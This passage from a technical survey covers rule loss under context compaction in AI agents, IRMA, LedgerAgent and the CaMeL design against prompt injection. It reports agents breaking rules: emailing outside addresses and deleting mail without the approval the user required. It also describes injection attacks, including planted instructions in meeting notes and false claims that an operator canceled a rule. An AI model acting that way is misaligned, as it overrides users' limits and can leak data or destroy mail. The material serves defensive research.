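The researchers also tested 126 instructions that people had written in real software bug reports, such as one to ignore errors about sending tracing data. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of them. But when asked to choose between two actions after compaction, the model chose the one that followed the instruction 80 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 98 percent when the researchers restated the instruction. The model reached 80 percent even with LLMLingua-2, which kept fewer than 1 percent of the instructions. Many ordinary instructions probably ask for what an agent would do anyway,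 or can be inferred from its earlier work.

### Requests that break a lost rule

The effect is larger when a user later requests what the rule forbids. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with nine rules. Five were company policies, such as sending email only within the company or spending no more than 100 dollars. The other four were safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Each session stated the rule, continued with harmless tasks and ended with a forbidden request. A program then checked the agent's tool call for violations, such as an email to an outside address.

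The experiment tested seven models on each rule three times under each condition. The table gives the percentage of the 27 runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full transcript | After compaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
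| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 |

In a set of 405 runs with five of the models, agents broke 38 percent of the rules that were missing from the shortened transcript and none of the rules that survived in it. An agent that loses a rule therefore behaves roughly like one that never received it. Chen also says that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke more rules after compaction (59 percent) than with no rule at all (37 percent). Each result comes from 27 runs, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

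Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points and violations of safety norms by only 6. Models learn in training to refuse some dangerous requests, so they can refuse them without an instruction in the prompt. A company's spending limit, or a user's request to approve deletions first, may appear only in the prompt, where compaction can remove it.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. In a separate test of the five company policies, GLM-5.1 broke 7 percent of the rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. GLM's good result in the table therefore reflects how it summarizes rather than how carefully it acts. That result may also depend on the harness, since GLM broke the rule in 70 percent of 20 runs with the summarizing component of LangMem, a memory library for agents.

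Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 percent after four rounds. Chen showed that someone who can place text in an agent's context can make the agent more likely to lose a rule.

### Why task scores barely change

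The earlier comparisons of compaction on coding tasks mostly found little effect on success. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found similar results on longer tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, and their explanation also accounts for the lost rules.

They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness, OpenCode. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch, or train small language models. The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest.

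Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored only 0.38 on the research papers with the earliest compaction, compared with about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later. Gemini compacted too rarely for the study to measure an effect. The study used only 11 tasks, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed modest effects, especially in model training, where results varied widely.

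The summaries preserved rules less well than scores. The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules against cheating: not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7, although the summarizing prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

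The average number of missing rules rose from 0.9 in the first summary of a run to 1.9 in the tenth and 2.7 in the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a dropped rule rarely returns. But the models that compacted most often also dropped the most rules, which may account for part of the rise.

Salle and colleagues think the difference between scores and rules comes from where the information is stored. When an agent builds a program, the code stays on disk, so the agent can open the files to see what it has built if a summary leaves that out. A rule such as "don't use the internet" appears once, in the user's message, and can't be recovered from the code. An agent that has lost a rule also has no reason to look for it, because it doesn't know that anything is missing. One method in the study saved the whole transcript to a file before each compaction, but this didn't improve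 scores.

### Rules from real coding sessions

To see what happens when people give instructions as they go, the researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which compaction had occurred. They used a language model to identify 269 instructions that still applied at that point and to judge whether the next summary preserved them.

| Type of instruction | Dropped from summary | Later broken, if dropped | Later broken, if kept |
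|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What to build | 6.2% | No cases | 10 of 45 |
| How to work | 35.9% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| All types | 19% | 7 of 24 | 26 of 137 |

Summaries dropped 14 of 39 instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 6 of 96 descriptions of what to build. The first rate is about six times the second. With counts this small the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A second judge from another company found more losses overall (24.5 percent) and the same contrast between the two types.

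The last two columns count only instructions that became relevant again after compaction, which excludes half of the dropped ones. Of those counted, agents broke 29 percent of the dropped instructions and 19 percent of the kept ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider for instructions about how to work, where agents broke 4 of 7 dropped instructions and 3 of 19 kept ones, but these samples are very small.

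The program-rebuilding tasks also gave no clear result. The agent broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6 percent of cases when the summary had dropped the rule, and in 0.3 percent when the summary had kept it. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction, while the rule was still in its prompt.

These rates are far below the 37 percent in the inbox experiment and the 38 percent in Chen's. Both experiments used rules against something the agent was likely to do next, and Chen's sessions ended with a direct request to do it. In everyday work, most lost rules probably cause no harm, because the agent never has occasion to break them or would have followed them anyway. Losing Yue's instruction was more likely to cause harm, because cleaning up an inbox naturally leads to deleting mail.

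### Fading without deletion

An instruction can also lose its influence while it is still in the prompt. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage, which found that prohibitions weaken as a conversation grows and attributed this to the model spreading its attention over more text. If this weakening were the main problem, compaction might even help, because it shortens the prompt.

Chen tested this with GLM-5.1. The agent never broke the rule when given a full transcript that contained it. When given a summary that omitted the rule, the agent broke it in 60 percent of runs, and violations fell to zero when Chen added the rule to the same summary. The omission alone clearly caused the violations. But the full transcript was only 5,900 tokens, which is very short for an agent, so the test provides little evidence about whether a rule loses influence while it remains in a long transcript.

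Wang and colleagues' results are for tool-use transcripts of 100,000 tokens, each followed by a request that tested the instruction. The first three rows show how often the model chose the compliant answer from two options. The last row shows how often gpt-oss-120b complied when it could write its own reply or tool call, and covers six of the 15 instructions.

| Model and test | No instruction | At start of full transcript | At start, then compacted | Added after the summary |
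|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b, two answers | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, two answers | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, two answers | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free response | 27.8% | 73.4% | 31.8% | 99.7% |

An instruction at the start of a long transcript had almost no effect on Qwen3 and Gemma, even though it had not been removed. Compaction improved their compliance. About one summary in five contained the instruction, which then appeared close to the question with little other text around it.

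For gpt-oss-120b, the size of each drop depended on the test. When the model chose between two answers, compaction lowered compliance by only 7 points, but compliance with the full transcript was already 33 points below the best result. When the model wrote its own response, compaction lowered compliance by 42 points, and the full transcript lowered it by 26. The second test is closer to what an agent does, and its results suggest that both problems are serious for this model. All three models are fairly small, so stronger ones may follow distant instructions better.

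Fading also helps to explain why summaries lose instructions, because the model that writes the summary reads the same long transcript. When gpt-oss-120b summarized a 100,000-token transcript using OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 36 percent of the instructions at the start, 57 percent of those in the middle and 80 percent of those at the end. Halving the transcript's length raised the share kept from the start to 59 percent and barely changed the share kept from the end. A harness could therefore keep more instructions by compacting earlier, but it would then compact more often, and each extra summary could lose some of them.

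### Storing rules apart from the summary

A firmer request in the summarizing prompt to keep the user's rules helps, but not enough. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting instruction from the user. In the chat transcripts, the share of instructions that survived summarization rose from 1 to 25 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen3.

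Keeping a separate list of instructions worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and records any instruction meant to last beyond the current task. After compaction, the harness adds the list to the end of the summary. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the inserted instructions, depending on the type of transcript. With the list, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer 93 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent without it. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token transcript took at most 13 seconds.

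Chen's version, called constraint pinning, exempts rules from compaction and adds them back word for word after each summary. Pinning uses about 47 tokens, and it reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The agents also completed 99 percent of allowed requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

A harness can also exempt part of the transcript from compaction. In Chen's tests, rules in the system message, which the harness preserved, kept their full effect. So did rules in the oldest turn when the harness always kept that turn. Salle and colleagues point out that the coding agents in the JetBrains comparison kept their original task prompt, so they couldn't lose rules stated there. Keeping the original prompt doesn't protect a rule that the user adds later. Saving the rule to a memory file, as Yue's agent said it had done, works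 only if the harness reloads the file after compaction. In Chen's tests, memory entries that were part of the compacted text did almost as badly as ordinary user instructions.

Even with separate storage, the harness still has to recognize which messages contain lasting instructions. Wang and colleagues' small model records an instruction only if it would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several messages later, and discards doubtful cases. "Don't action until I tell you to" concerned one inbox, so the model might have treated it as part of the current task and left it out. The instructions inserted in the experiments were easier to recognize, since most tests introduced them with "For the rest of this session." Wang and colleagues also describe how instructions are added to the list but not how they are removed, so an agent might keep asking for approval after the user has stopped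 wanting it.

Agents broke a pinned rule in 17 percent of runs when text in the context falsely claimed that the operator had canceled it. Labeling the rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override reduced this to 10 percent. As long as rules and attempts to cancel them both reach the model as text, the model can't reliably tell who wrote them. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing rules.

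Storing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just repeated the instruction. A program that blocked every deletion until the user approved it would have prevented those cases.

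## IRMA: restating the request and the rules at every turn

A harness can repeat the user's instructions even when it hasn't removed anything from the transcript. Researchers at Arizona State University and Cisco designed a customer-service agent called IRMA (Input-Reformulation Multi-Agent) around this idea. Along with each new message, the model receives the customer's earlier messages, a checklist of relevant company rules and a short list of suggested tools.

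In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) ran IRMA five times on every τ-bench task. On average it succeeded about as often as an ordinary agent, but it solved many more tasks five times out of five.

### Four kinds of error

The researchers began by reading conversations from τ-bench in which GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent. They describe four kinds of error:

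- **User instruction hallucination.** The simulated customer departs from its instructions, which is a fault in the test rather than the agent.
- **Agent hallucination.** The agent leaves out part of the request or picks the wrong item or order.
- **Domain policy violation.** The agent breaks one of the company's rules.
- **Contextual misinterpretation.** The agent misunderstands what the customer wants, for example by treating an exchange as a return.

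They don't say how common each of the three agent errors was.

Their example of a broken policy is the Mei Davis task described earlier, in which the water bottle, pet bed and office chair all come from the same order. The shop exchanges items only from orders with the status "delivered", and a return changes that status. The agent returned the bottle first, so the tool rejected its attempt to exchange the other items.

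By luck, this left the database in the correct state. The run would still fail τ-bench's check, because the agent never mentioned the total savings or the refund for the bottle, and both amounts were required. It listed the savings only separately, as $14.18 on the bed and $27.46 on the chair.

Mishra and colleagues attribute such errors largely to models forgetting rules and requests in long conversations. This conversation was short, so the model may instead have failed to connect two rules from different parts of the policy.

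### What the model receives

IRMA adds three parts to the prompt:

- **Request store.** Ordinary code saves the customer's messages and repeats them, with no model involved.
- **Rule checklist.** A second model reads the customer's message and lists the policy rules that apply.
- **Suggested tools.** Another model call lists the most relevant tools, with a one-line reason for each.

Here is an invented example of the input after Mei Davis's third message:

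```
Customer's messages
  1. Return my water bottle. Exchange my pet bed and chair for cheaper ones.
  2. Mei Davis, zip code 80217.
  3. Use my Mastercard. How much would each exchange save?
```

Relevant rules
  - Returns and exchanges require an order with the status "delivered".
  - A return changes the status to "return requested".
  - Get an explicit yes before changing an order.

Suggested tools
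  - get_product_details: find the price of each version
  - exchange_delivered_order_items: exchange the bed and chair together
```

Seeing the first two rules side by side could make it easier for the agent to notice that it can't do both the return and the exchange. This depends on the second model selecting both rules. If that model misses one, the agent can still find it in the full policy, which remains in the system prompt.

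The checklist doesn't appear at every turn. When the customer is only answering the agent's question, the second model is supposed to return "None". So the agent may get no new reminder of the rules between the customer's final "yes" and changing the order.

Independent evidence supports collecting the customer's requests in one place. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models are more capable and reliable when all the requirements come in one instruction than when they are spread over several turns.

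The request store is ordinary code, so no model has to decide which instructions to keep. An instruction such as "Ask me before you pay" would stay in the prompt word for word, but a request that the customer later withdrew would stay too. The store also grows with every message. τ-bench scores don't measure whether the store improves user control.

### A prompt for asking questions first

IRMA also uses a system prompt called FACT (Follow-up Question Acting). In the researchers' tests, ReAct agents often called a tool too early and got an error before asking the customer for the missing information. FACT tells the agent to check the rules and ask for any missing details before it calls a tool. It also tells the agent to question placeholder values such as "XXX" and point out any conflict between the customer's claims and the company's records.

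The prompt includes a demonstration in which a customer wants a refund for three passengers, but the reservation lists only two, so the agent asks about the difference.

FACT also requires the agent to choose only from the suggested tools. If the list omits the right tool, an agent that follows this instruction can't use it.

### Results with GPT-4o

Mishra and colleagues compared IRMA with three other agents, all using GPT-4o. One used function calling, the model's built-in way of requesting tools, and another used ReAct. The third, self-reflection, had a second model check each planned tool call against the rules. The table gives average success (pass^1) and pass^5, in percent.

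| Agent | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^5 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Function calling | 42.4 | 20.0 | 60.5 | 26.1 |
| ReAct | 39.6 | 18.0 | 51.8 | 22.6 |
| Self-reflection | 44.8 | 20.0 | 51.1 | 18.3 |
| IRMA | 45.2 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 37.4 |

The preprint reports an overall average of 52.75 percent for IRMA and 51.4 percent for function calling. IRMA's average uses an airline score of 47.2, but the paper's other airline tables give 45.2, which would lower the average to about 51.7. With either figure, the difference from function calling is small enough to be due to chance. The differences within each domain, including IRMA's lower score in retail, are also small enough to be due to chance.

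The paper's abstract reports that IRMA beat function calling by 12.7 percent in overall pass^5. That figure is in percentage points and covers only the tasks left after the researchers removed those with wrong answer keys or customer errors. On those remaining tasks, IRMA's pass^5 was 45.2 percent for airline and 41.0 percent for retail, compared with 32.3 and 28.6 percent for function calling. On all the tasks, the average gain was 10.7 points, from 23.0 to 33.7 percent.

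The researchers take IRMA's larger percentage lead on the remaining tasks as a sign that it is more robust to faulty tasks. But judging by the scores, its lead in number of tasks stayed at 13 in retail and fell from five to four in airline. The percentage lead grew because the total fell from 165 tasks to 136.

### More tasks always solved, and more never solved

As with Anthropic's "think" tool, we can work out from the pass^k scores how many times each agent solved each task.

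| Successes in five runs | Airline, function calling | Airline, IRMA | Retail, function calling | Retail, IRMA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 43 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 25 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| 0 | 15 | 19 | 13 | 24 |

Across both domains, IRMA solved 58 tasks every time, compared with 40 for function calling. It also failed 43 tasks every time, compared with 28. These differences almost cancel out, with IRMA succeeding in 448 of 825 attempts and function calling in 454. By the Princeton group's measure of outcome consistency, IRMA scores 0.69 and function calling 0.55.

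The lead of 18 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if every task that either agent solved at least three times had a 50% chance of five straight successes, two equally good agents would rarely differ by more than about 13 tasks. The retail lead passes the same test on its own, but the airline lead of five tasks doesn't.

Function calling would still suit users who can check the result and try again, because it solved 137 tasks at least once, compared with 122 for IRMA.

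Mishra and colleagues don't explain why more tasks failed in every run with IRMA. Faulty tasks don't fully account for it, because the scores imply that after the researchers removed those tasks, 24 others still failed in every run with IRMA, compared with 13 with function calling. The helper models may make the same mistake each time, such as leaving out a rule or a tool, or the FACT prompt may make the agent hand some conversations to human staff too readily.

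Other harness changes have raised GPT-4o's average much more. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, reported 82.6 percent on the retail tasks, up from a baseline of 68.3. Their baseline was about eight points higher than the IRMA study's, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

### Testing the parts separately

The researchers tested each combination of the three parts, but only on the airline tasks:

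| Version | Average success | Tasks solved in all five runs, of 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Function calling | 42.4% | 10 |
| Request store | 41.6% | 8 |
| Rule checklist | 41.6% | 7 |
| Suggested tools | 42.4% | 5 |
| Store and tools | 44.8% | 6 |
| Checklist and tools | 38.0% | 8 |
| Store and checklist | 42.8% | 11 |
| All three | 45.2% | 15 |
| All three, with ReAct's prompt instead of FACT | 40.0% | 11 |

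No part on its own made the agent more consistent than function calling did. The store and checklist were the best pair, but the four-task gap between that pair and the full version could be due to chance. These tests would have been more informative in retail, which has more tasks and showed a clearer gain.

The FACT prompt may account for much of the airline gain. With ReAct's prompt, the three parts raised the number of tasks solved every time only from nine to 11. But adding FACT to function calling without the three parts lowered performance by 12 percent. The prompt and the added information may work only together, though the evidence, from 50 tasks, is weak.

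### Extra calls and mixed results on other models

Mishra and colleagues call IRMA efficient because its successful conversations were shorter, averaging 14.6 turns on airline tasks and 23.5 on retail tasks, compared with 15.7 and 26.6 for function calling. These counts don't include the helper models' work.

*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured that work using Qwen3-32B as the agent. Helpers generated about half of IRMA's output tokens on airline tasks and 58 percent on retail tasks. With IRMA, an airline task took 150 seconds on average, compared with 60 for a ReAct agent without extended thinking, and a retail task took 112 seconds, compared with 49.

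The same study, by largely the same group, tested IRMA's consistency on four open models. All the IRMA agents used Qwen2.5-72B for the helpers. The table gives pass^5.

| Agent model | Airline, function calling | Airline, IRMA | Retail, function calling | Retail, IRMA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.0% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.0% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 6.9% |
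| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.0% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 19.1% |

IRMA did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. Its clearest improvement was with Qwen2.5-72B, but ReAct did about as well with that model, scoring 10.0 and 20.9 percent. The gain in consistency with GPT-4o therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other models.

Saeidi and colleagues then used a language model to analyze each agent's failures and choose which helpers to keep. All the chosen versions for τ-bench kept the request store, most kept the rule checklist and none kept the suggested tools. These versions had a higher pass^5 than function calling in all eight comparisons. However, the group appears to have chosen the helpers and tested them on the same tasks, which would exaggerate the benefit. The request store kept only the last two to six customer messages, so in a longer conversation it could drop a standing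 instruction given at the start.

### Restating facts and enforcing rules with code

A related method has worked well on newer models. In *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), ordinary code recorded what the tools returned, such as an order's status, and added the full record to the prompt before every model call. Code also checked each proposed change against rules a developer had written in advance. In one airline task, a customer demanded a refund for a basic economy ticket that didn't qualify. The model tried to cancel the booking, but the code blocked the call.

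The group ran each τ²-bench task four times:

| Model and tasks | Function calling, pass^1 | LedgerAgent, pass^1 | Function calling, pass^4 | LedgerAgent, pass^4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5, airline | 69.0% | 74.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 57.5% | 70.6% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 90.8% | 76.5% | 71.9% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5, airline | 66.5% | 76.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% |
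| GLM-5, retail | 61.0% | 67.1% | 26.3% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5, telecom | 80.3% | 75.9% | 50.9% | 62.3% |

With GPT-5.2, average success on the airline and retail tasks rose by 15.5 points. In telecom, GLM-5 showed the same pattern as IRMA, with a lower average but better consistency, while Kimi K2.5 got worse on both measures.

These results don't show how much restating the facts helped, because LedgerAgent also blocked calls that broke the rules. The group tested the record without the rule check on 20 telehealth tasks. Average success rose by 7.5 to 10 points for the three models, but 20 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

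Uddin and colleagues also compared LedgerAgent with IRMA and found a pass^4 of 17.1 percent for LedgerAgent and 9.6 percent for IRMA. They don't name the model used for this comparison or give a function-calling score. Neither this study nor *FAMA* shows whether IRMA improves on function calling with a 2026 model.

### Whether repetition itself helps

Reminders may help because they repeat the task's details or just because they prompt the model to act. *Omni-Life* (2026) compared the two in assistants that watch live video and must speak up when something relevant happens. Across 400 videos, all five models caught more of these moments when the full task was repeated every second than when they were given a general reminder to continue, though one model caught only one more. This suggests that the details matter, at least for this kind of task.

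Studies of how well models keep to an assigned style or personality give some idea of when to repeat an instruction. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that, in long coding sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, giving an instruction before the session and again just before the test question restored the required style as well as an instruction with a demonstration did. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models kept to an assigned personality about as well as before across intervals with a reminder, but drifted in intervals without one. The intervals without a reminder include the start of each conversation, so timing may explain part of the difference.

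## CaMeL: tool outputs held in variables the planner never reads

LedgerAgent's code could block a bad call, but its model still read everything the tools returned. In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design in which the model that plans the task never reads tool outputs. That model writes a program, and the outputs stay in the program's variables. Instructions hidden in an email or web page therefore can't add steps to the task. In outside tests, CaMeL blocked almost every attack but completed far fewer of the users' tasks.

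Planning before any tool has run is an older idea, and its first purpose was to save tokens.

### ReWOO: a plan with labels for missing results

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent's work between a planner that writes all the steps at once, a worker that runs the tools, and a solver that reads the steps and results and writes the answer. The planner uses labels such as #E1 for results that don't exist yet. The planner's prompt included hand-written example plans, six of them for HotpotQA, the set of multi-step questions used in the ReAct experiments.

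One question asks who made a 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. The planner wrote four steps, shortened here:

```
#E1 = Wikipedia[Jon Raymond Polito]
#E2 = LLM[Name the 1989 comic book, given #E1]
#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2 film version]
#E4 = LLM[Who made #E2, given #E3?]
```

The worker filled in the labels in order. #E1 became Polito's biography, which lists several films. A language model, used as a tool, chose *The Rocketeer* for #E2. #E3 became an article about that film, and #E4 became Dave Stevens, who created the character. The solver gave Stevens as the answer. ReAct reached the same answer by looking up the actor and then the film.

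The answer is almost certainly wrong. According to the article in #E3, Stevens sold the film rights in 1983, so the comic can't have begun in 1989. Polito's biography also lists *The Crow*, based on a comic by James O'Barr that first appeared in 1989. When the conflicting date arrived, ReWOO had no step left for choosing another film, while ReAct could have gone back and chosen another but didn't.

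### Fewer tokens, similar accuracy

On 1,000 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, ReWOO was right 42.4 percent of the time and ReAct 40.8 percent, a difference that could be chance. ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question, 80 percent fewer than ReAct's 9,795. The input tokens explain most of the saving:

```
ReAct   k × (C + S + Q)  +  all earlier steps, sent again at each step
ReWOO   2 × (C + Q) + S  +  each step and its result, sent once

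k  steps    C  instructions    S  worked examples    Q  question
```

ReAct sends the model its worked examples at every step, including long tool outputs from other questions. ReWOO sends its examples only to the planner, and they contain no tool outputs. Caching now makes resending ReAct's examples much cheaper.

ReWOO scored higher than ReAct on all six public benchmarks. The individual scores give an average gain of about 2.6 points, although the paper's text gives 4.4. On three of the benchmarks, the only example came from an unrelated set of questions. Mismatched examples hurt performance far more in the ALFWorld tests, but the ALFWorld prompt left out some of the commands, while ReWOO's prompt described every tool.

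Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2 percent. ReAct tended to alternate between failing tools until it ran out of space. ReWOO's solver probably answered from the model's training, which helps the score but gives the user an unsupported answer.

Planning without seeing tool outputs can require long plans. To put a vase in a safe in one ALFWorld room, the planner would need steps for searching up to 26 other places, because it can't know where the vase is. CaMeL's planner writes programs, which could search those places with a loop. NVIDIA's *ReWOO Agent* still offers the original ReWOO design as part of a toolkit.

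### A document for Bob

An agent that reads tool outputs may obey instructions in them, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that no known method reliably makes a model follow instructions in one part of its prompt and ignore them in another.

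In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), builds on this idea.

In their main example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner sees this request and the tool definitions, but not the notes. It might write this simplified program:

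```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, the program that carries out these lines, records where each value came from and who may read it. With invented values, it would have this information before the last line:

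| Variable | Value | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Two pages of text | Notes file |
| `doc_name` | "Budget draft" | Notes file |
| `address` | bob@partner.example | Notes file |
| `document` | The budget | User's drive and notes file |

The `address` variable inherits its source from `notes`, even though the quarantined model produced it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, each policy is a Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call. A policy for email might allow any address the user has marked as trusted. Bob's address came from the notes and isn't marked as trusted, so the interpreter asks the user before sending anything.

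### What text in the notes can change

Suppose someone adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to send out every file on the drive. The quarantined model reads the line but has no tools, and its answer can only go into `doc_name` or `address`. The program has no step for sending every file, so the instruction has no effect.

If the line instead gives a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may return that address, and the program will send the document there unless the policy or the user stops it. Willison's original design had this weakness, which CaMeL's records and policies are meant to fix.

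*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the first kind of protection control-flow integrity. The agent can follow only the paths in a program written from the user's request and other trusted information. Tool outputs can still determine which of those paths it takes. For example, if the program marks the email urgent when the notes mention a deadline, the text of the notes determines whether the email is marked urgent.

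*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much this protection achieves by itself, using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what an agent reads. Of 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. The other 47 could succeed using calls already in the program, such as a payment with a different recipient. A fixed plan therefore blocks about two thirds of the attacks, and policies have to block the rest.

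A user's request can also let untrusted text control which tools run. When the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named. Two attacks succeeded this way with policies turned off.

The planner's prompt contains no tool outputs, so they can't push the user's instructions out of it. The policies don't depend on the prompt. If Yue had given her inbox request to such an agent, the planner could have left deletion out of the program, and a policy could have required her approval for any deletion. But an instruction that no policy covers takes effect only if the planner writes it into the program.

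### Fewer tasks completed

The CaMeL paper describes a design that "effectively solves" AgentDojo, which applies to the benchmark's attacks but not to its user tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite reductions in task completion of up to 30 percent for CaMeL and similar defenses, compared with undefended agents.

Two groups have since rerun CaMeL without attacks. Garby and colleagues ran 16 banking tasks three times each, with policies on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a defense of the same name as the paper, which keeps the ordinary loop of calling a tool and reading the result. The comparison covers all 97 AgentDojo tasks, which involve Slack messages, travel and office work as well as banking.

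| Test | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, policies off | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| All tasks | CaMeL | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| All tasks | SecureClaw | 59 of 97 (61%) |

None of the 629 attacks in the SecureClaw comparison succeeded against CaMeL. In the banking tests, CaMeL with policies on blocked every attack in the runs that finished. The banking figures show the downside of the policies rather than of the whole design, because CaMeL still plans in advance when the policies are off.

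Some failures have nothing to do with policies. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports 5,581 attacked runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 in which CaMeL resisted the attack but didn't finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then ended with a message. Such results depend heavily on how well the model writes programs. They also make the security figures less impressive, since an agent that stops early gives an attacker little to exploit.

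### The same six tasks every time

The banking results also show how consistent the models were across runs. With policies on, Garby and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of 37.5 percent plus or minus 26.6 points for both models. Given 16 tasks run three times each, the interval can be that wide only if each task either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. Each model therefore solved the same six tasks in every run and never solved the other ten.

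The same method shows that GPT-5.2 with policies off solved nine tasks three times, two twice and one once, and never solved the other four. Turning policies on reduced its average success rate by 29 percentage points but its pass^3 by only 19, from 56 to 38 percent.

This is probably because a policy's decision depends on where a value came from, which stays the same from run to run. If a task requires paying a bill described in a file, the interpreter will block the payment each time. Users could learn which requests the agent can't complete alone. Sixteen tasks are too few to show that this holds for other kinds of work.

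### Counting approvals

Benchmarks usually count a blocked call as a failure, but a real agent could ask the user to approve it. The undefended agents in the same comparisons act without asking for approval. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that this comparison is unfair because commercial agents normally ask before taking consequential actions. They propose measuring how many tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task.

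In the AgentDojo tests, the basic agent had to ask for approval before every consequential call. Tracking where data came from let the harness skip up to a third of these requests with no loss in completed tasks. By this measure, a defense can let an agent do more without supervision even if it appears to make the agent less capable.

### Plans for screens the planner hasn't seen

CaMeL's planner has to anticipate what the tools might return. This is manageable on AgentDojo, where the planner's programs average about five tool calls and four branches. Anticipating results is much harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

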